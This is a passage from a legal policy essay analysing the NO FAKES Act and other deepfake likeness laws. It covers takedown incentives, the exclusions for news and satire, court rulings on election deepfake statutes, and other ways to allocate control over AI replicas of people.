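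YouTube's later figures support the same conclusion. In the first half of 2021, its automated Content ID system made more than 722 million copyright claims. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them but won about 60% of the disputes. Disputes may have been rare because most claims were correct, or because many uploaders didn't know how to object or were afraid to. The comparison with takedowns is imperfect, since these claims often redirect a video's advertising income instead of removing the video. But most of these uploaders could object online, without finding a notary.

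Penalties for false takedown notices have had little effect under copyright law. In 2007, Universal had YouTube remove Stephanie Lenz's 29-second video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song. The Ninth Circuit later held that a sender must consider whether a use is fair, but that an honest belief is enough even if it is unreasonable. Lenz's case lasted about a decade and ended in a settlement. The NO FAKES penalty would have helped her in one respect, because she had almost no financial loss to prove and the bill would guarantee $25,000. She would still have had to show that Universal knew its notice was false or had not considered the question in good faith.

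Hosts that face no liability can leave up images they should remove. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), researchers at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X and reported half as copyright violations and half as nonconsensual nudity. X removed all the images in the first group within 25 hours and none in the second over three weeks. The test was small and took place before the Take It Down deadline, but a victim who could not claim copyright was unlikely to get an image removed quickly.

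The Cato Institute cites Google's data showing that about half of requests under Europe's right to be forgotten are improper, and treats this as a sign of abuse. But Google could know the figure only by examining the requests, so a host facing legal risk does not always comply blindly. Google can afford reviewers, and European law does not set a fixed penalty for each wrong refusal. A small video site facing $25,000 for each clip it wrongly refused to remove would be more likely to take down whatever it was asked to.

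### A satirical clip in the last week of a campaign

Suppose the NO FAKES Act is in force and an election for governor falls on a Tuesday. On the Wednesday before, an anonymous comedian posts a realistic generated video of one candidate singing a love song to an oil refinery. Assume a court would eventually find it lawful satire. On Thursday morning the candidate's campaign sends a notice, and the site removes the video within an hour. When supporters upload the same file again, the site's filter removes it.

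The comedian finds a notary and sends a counter-notice on Friday. To keep its safe harbor, the site must wait two weeks to restore the video, until ten days after the election. It could restore the video sooner, or could have ignored the original notice, and it would owe nothing if a court agreed that the video was satire. But it would be giving up guaranteed protection for one clip by a user it may not know.

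The campaign has little reason to hesitate, because a $25,000 penalty would be a small expense in a race for governor and would come long after the vote. The comedian might not win it, since the campaign could say that it had considered the satire exclusion and honestly believed it did not apply. Politicians do make such judgements about attacks on their allies. According to the Cato Institute, Senator Peter Welch argued in committee that the bill was needed because an AI-generated ad attacking Representative Becca Balint, one of its House sponsors, "was not satire".

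The campaign could also use a copy of the notice and a sworn declaration to get a subpoena from a court clerk requiring the site to identify the comedian. No judge would first consider whether the video was lawful. The bill would let the campaign use the information only to protect rights under the act, but the campaign would still know the comedian's name.

A fake clip of the candidate confessing to bribery, posted on the same Wednesday, would follow the same timetable, and voters would be better off without it. If the site had to leave disputed clips up for 14 days, the candidate's notice could not get the fake removed before the election. The site therefore has to tell the joke from the fraud on Thursday morning, even though the candidate's lawyers will describe both in the same words.

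## Do the exceptions for news and commentary protect the press?

The site that carried the comedian's video could follow the notice procedure without deciding whether the video was satire, but a newspaper or broadcaster could not, because it chooses what it publishes. The NO FAKES Act's knowledge requirement would also give the press little protection, because a reporter who shows a fake clip to expose it knows that the clip is a replica and that the person in it never agreed. The newsroom would therefore depend on the bill's exclusions, which exempt certain uses from the ban.

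### Five exclusions and their conditions

The text that the U.S. Senate committee reported excludes these uses:

| Excluded use | Condition | Example that should qualify |
|---|---|---|
| News, public affairs or sports broadcast or account | It is "bona fide", and the replica is its subject or materially relevant to its subject | A report on a fake video of a senator |
| Documentary, historical or biographical portrayal of people as themselves | The use does not create a false impression that the person took part in an authentic recording | A captioned re-enactment of an explorer's last speech |
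| Commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody | It is "bona fide", and the use is consistent with the public interest in such work | A sketch mocking a governor's speech |
| Fleeting or negligible use | None | A fake that plays for a second on a screen behind a reporter |
| Advertisement for any of these | The replica is relevant to the work advertised | A trailer for the documentary |

The relevance condition prevents a station from using replicas freely just because its programme is news. The station could show a cloned newsreader in a report about cloned newsreaders, but it could not have a clone of a famous newsreader present the bulletin, because the replica would have nothing to do with the stories.

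The documentary exclusion also has a special rule for music. A film about a dead singer could use a cloned voice to read her diary, as long as the audience would not take it for a real recording. If the cloned voice sang on the soundtrack, the film would lose the exclusion except to the extent the First Amendment protected the use.

None of the five exceptions applies to a replica that depicts sexually explicit conduct. The bill takes its definition of that conduct from a federal criminal statute, which covers real or simulated sex acts and lascivious display of the genitals, so nudity alone probably doesn't qualify. If a campaign circulated a sexual deepfake of an opponent, a reporter could describe the video but could not publish it uncensored, however newsworthy it was.

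The committee also changed who can rely on the list. The introduced bill excluded replicas "produced or used" for news or commentary, but the substitute excludes only those "used" that way. An honest news report can therefore show a fraudster's fake, because the fraudster's motive is irrelevant. Someone who passes off a comedian's replica as real cannot defend that use by saying the comedian made it as satire.

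Libraries, archives and nonprofit schools have separate exclusions. The school exclusion covers an accredited institution and its employees when they act without any commercial purpose. It does not mention students, so the editors of a college newspaper would probably need to rely on the news exclusion.

Tennessee, California and New York have similar lists of exceptions. California's AB 1836 and New York's section 50-f protect only the dead, so a journalist covering a living politician has little to fear from them. Tennessee's law protects the living. Its news exception looks more generous than the federal one because it covers "any" news account, with no "bona fide" or relevance condition. But, as with the rest of Tennessee's list, a publisher relying on it must still show that the First Amendment protects the use.

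### Five newsroom decisions

Suppose a generated video of a governor resigning spreads overnight, and a local paper publishes part of it under the headline "This video is fake". The replica is the subject of the article, so the news exclusion clearly covers its use, and the paper could also use an excerpt to promote the article. In Tennessee a judge would also have to find that the First Amendment protects the report, but almost certainly would.

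A harder case is one in which a broadcaster obtains a transcript of a private call where a mayor offers a city contract to a donor, then uses software to read the mayor's lines in a clone of his voice. The transcript is probably safe to publish. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who had played an illegally intercepted call on a matter of public concern, because he had not taken part in the interception. That ruling does not settle whether the cloned audio is protected, because the mayor spoke the words but the audio is not a recording of him.

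The mayor would argue that an actor could have read the lines, so the clone adds drama but nothing relevant to the story. The broadcaster would answer that the story is about what this man said, and that hearing his voice helps the audience follow it. The mayor's reading fits the text better, since the text requires the replica itself to be materially relevant, not just the person it depicts. But judges are usually reluctant to second-guess how a newsroom presents a story, so the broadcaster might well win.

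A documentary could use the same audio under the biographical exclusion, provided it did not create a false impression that the mayor had made the recording. The 2021 film *Roadrunner* shows how such an impression can arise. Its director used software to speak lines that the late Anthony Bourdain had written, in his voice, and the film did not tell viewers which lines those were, so an audience could reasonably have assumed that Bourdain recorded them. Although the bill says an AI notice is no defence, a label could still be evidence that nobody got a false impression. The drafters knew how to rule out such evidence, because the limit for coincidental resemblance expressly bars disclaimers as evidence, but the rule on AI notices does not.

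The news exclusion has no condition about false impressions. A broadcaster that left the mayor's cloned voice unlabelled could argue that it needed only this exclusion. The text supports that argument, because a use has to fit just one of the five exclusions. But a judge who disliked the result could hold that a news account is not "bona fide" if it misleads its audience about its evidence.

Suppose two witnesses tell a documentary team that a police chief, at a closed meeting, ordered officers to destroy records. Nobody filmed the meeting, so the team generates the scene with AI. The biographical exclusion permits "some degree of fictionalization", which should cover the furniture and the chief's gestures. It is less clear whether it covers dialogue that the witnesses remember differently. A caption kept on screen throughout would probably prevent a false impression, but one shown only at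 the start might not help a viewer who tunes in late. If a stranger later posts the scene without the caption, the stranger's use, not the team's, creates the false impression. The chief could also sue for defamation if no such order was given, and none of the bill's exclusions would affect that claim.

Documentaries can also use software to protect a source. Replacing a whistleblower's face with a generated one hides her identity while preserving her expressions better than blurring does. Once viewers cannot recognize her, the result is not a replica of her, but it could be a replica of someone the new face resembles. The 2020 documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* used the faces of volunteers to disguise people fleeing persecution. Under the bill, a film-maker who did that would need each volunteer to sign a licence that described the use. The biographical exclusion would not remove this requirement,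 because the volunteers do not appear as themselves. If the software invented a face that happened to look like a stranger's, the limit for coincidental resemblance would protect the film-maker unless the stranger was a public figure whose likeness had commercial value.

In the fifth case, a freelancer publishes a newsletter that mixes reporting with advocacy. She includes a generated clip of a senator to illustrate how he might answer a question he has refused to take. He says that she isn't a journalist. The bill does not define "bona fide", but the term describes the broadcast or account, not the person who made it, so she should not need an employer or a press card to qualify for the exception.

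A judge would still need some way to recognize "bona fide" news, a term that already appears in the federal law requiring broadcasters to give rival candidates equal airtime. In applying that law, the Federal Communications Commission has asked whether a programme is regularly scheduled, whether the broadcaster controls it, and whether its choices reflect news judgement or a wish to help a candidate. A freelancer who publishes irregularly and supports a party would do badly on that test, and so might many pamphleteers the First Amendment has always protected. She could also claim that the clip is commentary, but that exclusion has its own "bona fide" requirement, and the senator would say that inventing his answer doesn't criticize anything he actually said.

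### What courts have done to election deepfake laws

The wording of the exceptions matters less if the laws are unconstitutional. Sheffner objects that the new replica laws, like older publicity laws, restrict speech based on its content. He also quotes the law professor Eugene Volokh, who argued in 2003 that publicity laws should face strict scrutiny even if a court considered them content-neutral, because they leave the speaker no other adequate way to convey the same thing. No court seems to have ruled on this for the new replica laws. The closest evidence comes from laws on election deepfakes, which twenty states had by the end of 2024, according to a count Sheffner cites.

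In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839, a state law that banned "materially deceptive" audio and video of candidates if it was reasonably likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. Anyone who received the material could sue, and satire was lawful only if it carried a notice as large as the statute required. California passed the law after Christopher Kohls made a parody advertisement in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris said things she had never said, and Elon Musk shared it without the parody label.

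Judge John Mendez found that the law discriminated in three ways. It applied only to certain subjects, it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, and it treated candidates and broadcasters more leniently than other speakers. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections. But he found that the state had not shown it needed this law, because it could have relied on defamation, privacy and copyright claims, encouraged fact-checking, limited the ban to lies about how to vote, or let only the harmed candidates sue. He also wrote that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke", and the required notice would have filled the screen in many videos.

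Judge Mendez also found the law too vague, since the same clip might repel some voters and attract others. The state's own lawyer would not say whether the Harris video broke the law. The order protects only the plaintiffs, who include the satirical website the Babylon Bee. Mendez had already ruled against a companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to take down such material, but Legal Newsline reports that he relied on section 230, not the First Amendment.

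In January 2026 a federal judge in Hawaii reached the same result in another case brought by the Babylon Bee. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes the decision at length. Hawaii's law applied from February until the general election in even-numbered years. It required a notice throughout a video, in letters as large as any others on the screen. The state's expert agreed that teaching people to recognize deepfakes would work, but thought it would cost more than a ban. The judge replied that a state cannot sacrifice speech for efficiency.

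A Montana judge blocked a third law on 16 September 2026, again only for the people who sued. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* describes the case. A political committee had added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates on its flyers, and three of the candidates filed complaints. The judge held that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint and was broader than necessary. Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* that the state could not stop the committee or its treasurer, a former legislator, from using AI-generated advertisements in that election.

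Minnesota's law still stands, but no court has yet decided whether it is constitutional. It covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes the appeals court's ruling that Kohls could not challenge the law because his videos carried a parody label, which put them outside the ban. A legislator who had shared the Harris video without the label could sue, but she was refused a preliminary injunction because she had waited sixteen months to ask for one. Weld's *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law* (2025) reports that X also failed to block the law, because it had not shown that the law could harm it. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*, a page by Kohls's lawyers, reports that the appeals court declined to rehear his case, which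 may now proceed alongside X's.

### How far those rulings reach

The NO FAKES Act could still survive despite these decisions, because it avoids several of the faults that Judge Mendez found in California's law. It bans flattering replicas as well as hostile ones, does not single out elections, and does not require anyone to display a notice. Only the person depicted, another right holder or a record label with an exclusive contract could sue, which is close to one of the narrower alternatives he suggested. In his case the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, compared California's law to older rules against misappropriating a person's image, but conceded that California's was broader. A federal right based on likeness would have a stronger basis in those older rules.

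The NO FAKES Act looks more vulnerable than California's AB 2839 on proof of harm. Judge Mendez objected that AB 2839 punished speech that was merely likely to cause harm, and the NO FAKES Act would award $5,000 with no evidence of harm. A label like the one that took Kohls's videos outside Minnesota's law would not take them outside the bill. Trendacosta, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, complained that the bill would expand censorship without addressing the real privacy harms, which in constitutional terms is an objection to its tailoring. The bill would cover an honest parody, which its maker would then have to defend, but not scam calls that use a cloned voice.

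One of the three main replies from the bill's defenders is that *Zacchini* let a performer sue a television news programme, so the press has no general immunity from publicity claims. That is true, but the case concerned a real performance, so it better supports a claim by an actor whose livelihood is at stake than one by a mayor who dislikes a news report.

Another reply is that the Constitution gives little protection to deception. *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) limits this argument. The Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and held that a false statement does not lose protection merely because it is false. The government can still punish lies that defraud or defame people, so it can probably punish a replica that tricks viewers into believing that the person endorsed something. But the NO FAKES Act does not require deception, so this defence covers only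 some of what the bill bans. The defence is stronger for statutes that still require a replica to fool a reasonable person, such as the publicity laws of Montana and Washington.

The most persuasive reply is that the bill's definition is narrow, so a satirist could still use a cartoon, a human impressionist, genuine footage or words. Courts may accept that this leaves enough room for criticism. Critics of the bill can answer that a joke sometimes depends on realism, and Judge Mendez relied on the principle that speakers know best what they want to say and how to say it.

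The bill would also be harder to strike down entirely. A litigant who challenges a whole statute under the First Amendment must normally show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its valid ones, as the Supreme Court explained in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Judge Mendez thought that California's law was invalid in every application because it discriminated against particular viewpoints. A court could not easily say this of the NO FAKES Act, which would validly cover many fake endorsements. It would more likely leave the act in force and protect publishers one at a time, after each had been sued or credibly threatened.

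State laws on the likenesses of the dead seem more open to constitutional challenge. California's AB 1836, for instance, makes even an unwitting distributor liable. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them, because sellers would then offer only the books they had inspected. A pending case over Minnesota's ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs may clarify how that principle applies to AI. The legislature passed the ban 197 to 1, and xAI sued five days before it took effect. According to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026), the judge refused to suspend the law partly because a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner. Kosseff writes in *Musk's Minnesota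 Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (2026) that the Eighth Circuit's review may settle what state of mind AI companies must have before a court can hold them liable.

### The price of proving an exception

An exclusion helps a publisher only if the publisher can prove that it applies and can afford to do so. Courts would probably place the burden of proof on the publisher, although the bill's wording might suggest that the plaintiff has to disprove the exclusion. The bill provides that an excluded use "shall not be considered" a violation. The copyright statute similarly provides that fair use "is not an infringement", yet the Supreme Court treats fair use as a defence that the defendant must prove.

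Publishers would also lose a protection they have against state claims. When Olivia de Havilland sued FX, the company used California's anti-SLAPP statute, which lets a defendant ask for early dismissal of a lawsuit over speech on a public issue and usually recover its legal fees. The Ninth Circuit does not allow defendants to use that statute against federal claims. The bill's own fee rule would not make up for this, because it covers only suits brought in bad faith, which would not include a suit by a sincere but mistaken mayor.

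A judge could still dismiss a lawsuit over the paper's report on the fake resignation after watching the report, without hearing any evidence. Lawsuits over the mayor's cloned voice and the freelancer's clip would cost more to defend, because whether a work is "materially relevant" or "bona fide" depends on facts about how the audience understood it and how its maker produced it. A national network can pay to litigate those questions, but a local paper with four reporters may decide to have an actor read the transcript instead.

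Sheffner lists the National Association of Broadcasters, the trade body for American radio and television stations, among the supporters of the 2025 version of the bill, along with the Authors Guild. Stations' own newsreaders are likely targets, because a familiar face like Karen Hepp's is useful to scammers and advertisers. Since its members can afford lawyers, the association may reasonably value the right to sue impostors more than it fears a lawsuit over a documentary. Critics who oppose the bill on free speech grounds, including the EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union, are more concerned about speakers without lawyers.

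### Politicians as plaintiffs

The right would belong to everyone, including senators and mayors. Sheffner says three harms led to the new laws: sexual deepfakes, the replacement of performers, and politicians' fear of fakes about themselves. The Montana case shows that candidates use such laws against opponents when they can. The state official who enforced the rules eventually said he would dismiss the three complaints, but by then the committee had received letters telling it to answer an investigation by a deadline. The judge let the committee's lawsuit continue despite the official's statement.

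The committee's flyers would also be a hard case under the federal bill. Each began as a genuine photograph, so a candidate would have to show that adding a flag and pronouns materially altered the picture's fundamental character. She could plausibly argue that it did, because the new picture attributed a political position to her. The committee would claim the exclusion for commentary, and its claim would be strong if readers understood the flag as an exaggerated criticism of her voting record. If they thought she had posed with the flag, a judge would have to decide whether a misleading political attack is "bona fide" commentary. A candidate who lost the election would have three years to sue.

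Supporters can point out that *Hustler v. Falwell* still bars a politician from recovering for a parody that nobody took as fact, and that the bill penalizes false takedown notices. But the penalty does not apply to weak lawsuits, and a politician can threaten to sue without ever filing. The bill also lacks the stricter standard of fault that public officials must meet in defamation cases. It is much easier to prove that a satirist knew a replica was unauthorized, because satirists do not ask their targets for permission.

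### A fixed list or a balance

The Senate bill's list of exclusions is better for a newspaper exposing the fake clip of the governor resigning than the case-by-case balancing that the Copyright Office preferred, because an editor can read the exclusion and publish within the hour. Under a balancing test, the newspaper's lawyer would have to predict how a judge would weigh the newspaper's purpose, the harm to the governor and how much of the clip it used.

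The broadcaster with the mayor's transcript might prefer a balancing test to a list of exceptions. A judge who could weigh everything might notice that the label was clear, the words were accurate, the subject was important and the mayor lost no money. Under the list, the judge has to ask whether the voice was materially relevant, and strengths on other points don't count. The drafters have made the list more flexible with terms such as "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest", but those terms bring back much of the uncertainty that a list is supposed to remove. They are also close to the kind of value judgement that Judge Mendez found too vague.

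Tennessee's law exempts a use only if it is on the list of exceptions and the First Amendment protects it, which is the least helpful combination for publishers. Under the federal bill, either is enough, so a publisher whose work fits none of the exclusions could still argue that the Constitution protects it. Publishers could also contest a takedown using any valid legal defence. The person demanding the takedown must state a good-faith belief that the five exclusions do not apply, but need not consider whether the First Amendment protects the work.

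## Which allocation suits models that can imitate anyone?

Courts can weigh a newsroom's interests against a mayor's only after somebody sues. For most of publicity law's history, the defendants were companies like Ford and Samsung, which were easy to find and could afford to pay. De Lima (2026) argues in *Can the Right of Publicity Survive AI?* that generative AI has changed this, because finding an imitation, tracing its maker and obtaining a remedy now cost more than almost any single claim is worth.

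Suppose someone with an anonymous account uses an AI clone of a teacher to sell diet pills. Under the NO FAKES Act, the teacher could claim at least $5,000. If he has a one in four chance of identifying the seller and collecting the money, a $5,000 claim is worth $1,250 to him, which would pay for about four hours of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. The act would also let him recover his legal fees, but only if he can find the seller.

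Cheap imitation also affects people whom hardly anyone would have paid a visual-effects studio to imitate. Goodyear (2026) notes in *Dignity and Deepfakes* that sexual and otherwise inappropriate deepfakes have targeted students and teachers at schools across the world.

Getting permission is harder too. A company that runs a general video model cannot contact the subject of every clip its users request. A fan who clones a singer's voice for forty listeners could write to her label, but negotiating would cost more than the song could earn. This is a reason to let people use a likeness first and pay afterwards, although the expense of suing is a reason to stop an imitation before anyone publishes it.

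### Ask first, use and pay, or no sale

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed gave lawyers a way to describe this choice. The law first decides who holds an entitlement, such as the right to pollute a stream or the right to clean water. It then decides how to protect the holder:

- Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts.
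- Under a liability rule, someone can take it without asking and pay a price that a court or agency sets.
- Under an inalienability rule, the holder may not sell it even to a willing buyer.

The same entitlement can come under all three rules. A homeowner can refuse a private buyer at any price, but the government can take the house for a road if it pays compensation, and a sale the owner makes while very drunk may be invalid. Liability rules are most useful when bargaining would fail. If a town wants to build a park on land that a thousand people own, a few owners can hold out for an extravagant price, even though everyone would gain from a deal.

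Publicity law already mixes these rules. LeBron James wants a court order against PlayVision, which is a remedy under a property rule. Hugo Zacchini asked only for money for a past broadcast, so his claim seemed closer to a liability rule. The NO FAKES Act would let living people license replicas but not sell the right itself. Where the law exempts satire, the satirist holds the entitlement and can use the likeness without permission or payment.

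Courts have trouble setting the price under a liability rule for likenesses. A court can find out what land near the park sells for, but James already had an exclusive deal with Polymarket, so he might have refused PlayVision's ad at any price. A private person whose face appears in a sexual image has no market price that a decent court would want to use.

### Control over advertisements, or over realistic copies

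The narrowest allocation keeps the property rule for advertising and merchandise and leaves all other uses free. This is roughly Sheffner's position. Its supporters can say that other harms have their own laws: defamation law for damaging lies, fraud law for scam calls and the Take It Down Act for intimate images. Judges could also dismiss lawsuits over films at an early stage. *Mirrors that Talk* (2025), a University of Chicago report that also defines the right by its commercial setting, describes the present patchwork of laws as short-sighted and therefore recommends that Congress set one national rule.

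Supporters of the NO FAKES Act want people to control realistic copies of themselves, whatever the copies are for. The case for this is clearest for actors. *The Right of Publicity Can Save Actors from Deepfake Armageddon* (Preminger and Kugler, 2024) argues that a deepfake can compete directly with a performer because it can pass for them in a way that computer graphics or a stunt double in makeup could not. Studios can use deepfakes to cast dead actors in new productions, change casting months after filming, and generate extras. The same consent right would protect extras and stars, and neither would have to prove that a copy fooled anyone.

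Denmark has a bill of this kind, but it is not yet in force. According to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced it on 8 October and hoped it would take effect at New Year. Parliament does not appear to have passed it by early December. The start date has slipped before. *Copyright extension* (Teilmann-Lock, 2025) gave it as 31 March 2026, and in January the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) expected July.

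The earlier draft required consent for sharing realistic digital imitations of a person until 50 years after their death. It also gave subjects a legal basis for using the complaint procedures in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on hosts. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the October bill would still allow satire, parody and political or social criticism, except for misinformation that seriously endangers others. Stampe told reporters that courts would have to decide when satire was only an excuse, and that this would be difficult.

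Denmark chose to put the new right in its copyright law. Europeans have traditionally protected voice and image as personality rights, and Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) points out that treating them as intellectual property makes them potentially transferable. The culture committee of Denmark's parliament, Folketinget (2025), asked the minister to respond to the law professor Bernt Hugenholtz, who had called the plan the right idea in the wrong legal framework. In its question, the committee noted that copyright usually helps people share and sell creative work, while the bill is meant to stop people sharing imitations. If the right is transferable, a Danish singer could sign away her new control over her voice in her first recording contract.

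### Rothman's two questions

Rothman would ask whether the person depicted authorized the fake, and whether it deceives the public into thinking that it is an authentic recording. The first question protects the subject and the second protects everyone else. Her answers divide deepfakes of people into four kinds:

| Kind | Example | What the law should do |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized | Tom Hanks promoting a dental plan | Usually stop it, but leave room for nondeceptive commentary and storytelling |
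| Authorized | Eminem dancing with a younger replica of himself in a music video | Allow it unless it deceives the public |
| Deceptively authorized | Lovo's clones of two voice actors | Treat it like an unauthorized fake |
| Fictional | Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress | Allow it if viewers know or can easily tell |

Under this scheme, labeling a fake as fake does not by itself decide whether it is allowed. Rothman argues that a subject can suffer the same humiliation or loss of work whether or not the fake fools anyone, though the scale may differ. But she would protect some unauthorized fakes that nobody mistakes for real, such as political commentary and stories about historical events. She expects the First Amendment to give less protection to fakes that deceive people or could replace the subject's own work, particularly a performance.

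The second question also covers authorized replicas that mislead viewers, which a consent right does not. Suppose Khaby Lame's AI twin sells perfume in a livestream and viewers believe Lame himself is talking to them. He agreed to the replica, so he has no claim, and the NO FAKES Act would not give the viewers one. Rothman thinks the law should address this deception too. But no subject would sue over it, so the rule would need a public enforcer such as the Federal Trade Commission.

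Rothman also argues that separate deepfake laws for elections, pornography and performers have produced overlapping and sometimes conflicting rules. Laws aimed at one context may also be harder to defend in court, because they leave out similar fakes that do the same harm. Rules overlap in Europe too. IP Helpdesk (2026), an EU advice service for small businesses, lists rules that may apply to a deepfake, including copyright, performers' rights, personality rights, data protection, criminal law, platform responsibilities and transparency duties.

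### Dignity, payment and consent checks

Goodyear compares generative AI to the portable camera. In the late nineteenth century, amateurs known as "Kodak fiends" photographed strangers without permission, and newspapers spread such pictures. The right of privacy, from which the right of publicity grew, was a response to both the new way of copying a person and the new way of distributing the copy. Goodyear argues that deepfake law also has to deal with both, and that most existing claims deal with only one. Defamation and intimate-image laws address the victim's humiliation, but section 230 usually protects the host. Copyright and trademark claims can be brought against the host but have little to do with humiliation.

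His solution is to use the right of publicity for both purposes. Courts would treat it as intellectual property, so section 230 would not shield hosts from these claims. Hosts that learned of a deepfake would have to remove it or risk liability, much as they do with trademark infringement. Courts would also stop requiring a commercial use, so a student could sue over loss of control, damage to her reputation, or shame. Judges could consider how much harm the fake did, how valuable it was and what its maker intended. This needs no new statute, but the Ninth Circuit would have to abandon its reading of section 230 in *CCBill*.

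Someone who brings a dignity claim is defending their standing as a person, which is a reason not to let anyone else own the claim. According to The Penn Gazette's *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?*, Rothman told a House subcommittee in February 2024 that "no one should own another person", and objected to two draft bills that would have let companies control someone's voice and likeness forever. Ownership would also let a studio make an actress's replica perform after she had walked out. The studio can claim damages from her and sometimes stop her working for a rival, but no court will force her to act.

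Mundy-Jackson's conclusion is less absolute. He thinks the right lies somewhere between ordinary property and rights that nobody can give up, and that judges should refuse to enforce perpetual licences for deepfakes until legislatures decide what to allow.

A compulsory licence would instead remove the subject's veto. American copyright law lets anyone record their own version of a published song if they pay a rate set by a panel of federal judges. Congress could do the same for labelled replicas in songs, audiobooks and films. The fan with forty listeners could release his song legally, and the singer would collect a little from each of thousands of fans instead of suing a few of them. Under a collective licence, an organization would negotiate the price on behalf of many performers. In the Nordic countries, some collective copyright agreements also cover non-members, though many of these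 agreements let them opt out.

Paid licensing can also be voluntary. In 2023 the singer Grimes offered to split royalties equally with anyone who made a successful song using an AI version of her voice. Rothman describes a YouTube experiment, Dream Track, in which artists including John Legend and Sia let users generate songs in their voices.

The last candidate puts the consent check inside the model or the service that runs it. Its supporters can argue that prevention works better than any lawsuit, because the subject of a voice clone may not learn of it until thousands of people have heard it.

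### The same six cases under each rule

The first test case is PlayVision's ad, and the second is the courtroom drama, whose credits say that software generated the judge. In the third, a comedian makes a realistic video of a senator in an absurd situation. In the fourth, a broadcaster reads a mayor's words in a labeled clone of his voice. In the fifth, a nurse's ex-boyfriend posts a generated nude of her. In the last, a company sells a clone of the voice of an actor who had recorded scripts for what he thought was research.

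A good rule should stop the ad and the nude, and should let the comedian and the broadcaster work without permission as long as they don't seriously mislead people. The voice actor should be able to refuse a use he never agreed to. The film is contested, but Calabresi and Melamed's reasoning favours making the studio ask the actor's permission, because it has chosen one particular actor, she probably has an agent, and the two sides can easily negotiate a price without a court.

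| Case | Commercial uses only | Consent right | Rothman's questions | Dignity claim | Compulsory licence | Consent checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake endorsement | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Probably stops it | Outside the licence | Stop it on services that check |
| Synthetic actor | Allows it | Stops it | Probably stops it | Probably allows it | Allows it for a fee | Stop it on services that check |
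| Satire of a senator | Allows it | Allows it, but hosts may remove it | Allows it unless it deceives | Probably allows it | Outside the licence | Often block it |
| News reconstruction | Allows it | Probably allows it | Allows it if labelled | Probably allows it | Outside the licence | Often block it |
| Intimate image | Usually misses it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Outside the licence | Stop it on services that check |
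| Stock voice | Stops it | Mostly stops it | Stops it | Unclear | Allows it for a fee | Depend on an honest seller |

The compulsory licence in the table covers only labelled entertainment and narration, which is the version its supporters could best defend. A broader licence would let PlayVision keep running its ad for a fee, and would also require the comedian to pay for mocking a senator.

| Rule | Who decides | Who pays | Main error |
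|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial uses only | The subject for ads, the creator for everything else | Advertisers and sellers | Private people have no claim over most fakes |
| Consent right | The subject, then hosts and judges | Publishers that cannot prove an exclusion | Lawful satire and news disappear |
| Rothman's questions | The subject, then a judge | Whoever lacks real permission or deceives people | Nobody can be sure of the result in close cases |
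| Dignity claim | A judge | Whoever humiliates the subject | Performers lose work to flattering copies |
| Compulsory licence | The user, at a price an agency sets | The user | The subject cannot refuse |
| Consent checks | The developer | Developers, and users they wrongly refuse | Lawful work stops, while determined abusers use other tools |

The dignity claim is weak in the film case because the part is not degrading. The studio's judge may be wise and well dressed, and the actor's main complaint is that the studio did not hire her. The commercial rule does not help her either, although it works well for Lovo's clones because Lovo sold them.

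Consent checks are least reliable when the company running them also profits from the clone. Lovo told the actors' lawyers that it had permission, so a check that relied on Lovo's own records would have approved the voices. A check helps the nurse only if her ex-boyfriend uses a service that has one.

The commercial rule covers too little and the consent right covers too much. Under the commercial rule, which covers only selling, the nurse must rely on a separate statute that gives her no claim against the host. The consent right covers every realistic copy, so the comedian needs an exclusion, and his host may take the copy down before finding out whether one applies.

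### Which combination works best

Rothman's two questions produce the best results in the table, but they leave open who should enforce the rule and what a wrongdoer should pay. The best arrangement would probably use them to decide who needs permission, and add a dignity claim that nobody can sell, a fixed award under federal law, and consent checks when a user uploads somebody else's face or voice.

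Under that arrangement, advertisers and studios would have to ask first. The person depicted could refuse, and any licence would have to describe the uses and expire. A creator who used a replica for satire, news, history or political commentary would need no permission and pay nothing unless the work seriously misled people about what was real. A clear label would be strong evidence that the work did not seriously mislead. The arrangement differs most from the NO FAKES Act in how it treats labels, because an AI notice is no defence under the Act. By Post and Rothman's standard, it would also fit the First Amendment better.

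The dignity claim would cover harms that a label should not excuse. If a pupil posts a video of a teacher ranting in class and marks it "AI", the video deceives nobody but may still humiliate him in front of his colleagues. A judge could consider how degrading the video was, whether the person shown was a public figure and whether the video commented on a matter of public importance. The senator would usually lose under that test, and the nurse would always win.

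Consent checks work best on uploads. A general model can depict a senator by name, but a user who wants to depict a private person, such as a chemistry teacher, usually has to supply a photograph or a recording. A service could therefore ask for proof of consent when someone uploads a stranger's face and still let people make jokes about the powerful. Hosts would still need a notice procedure for material that passed the check. It should restore labelled political work within a day or two, because a 14-day wait can outlast a campaign.

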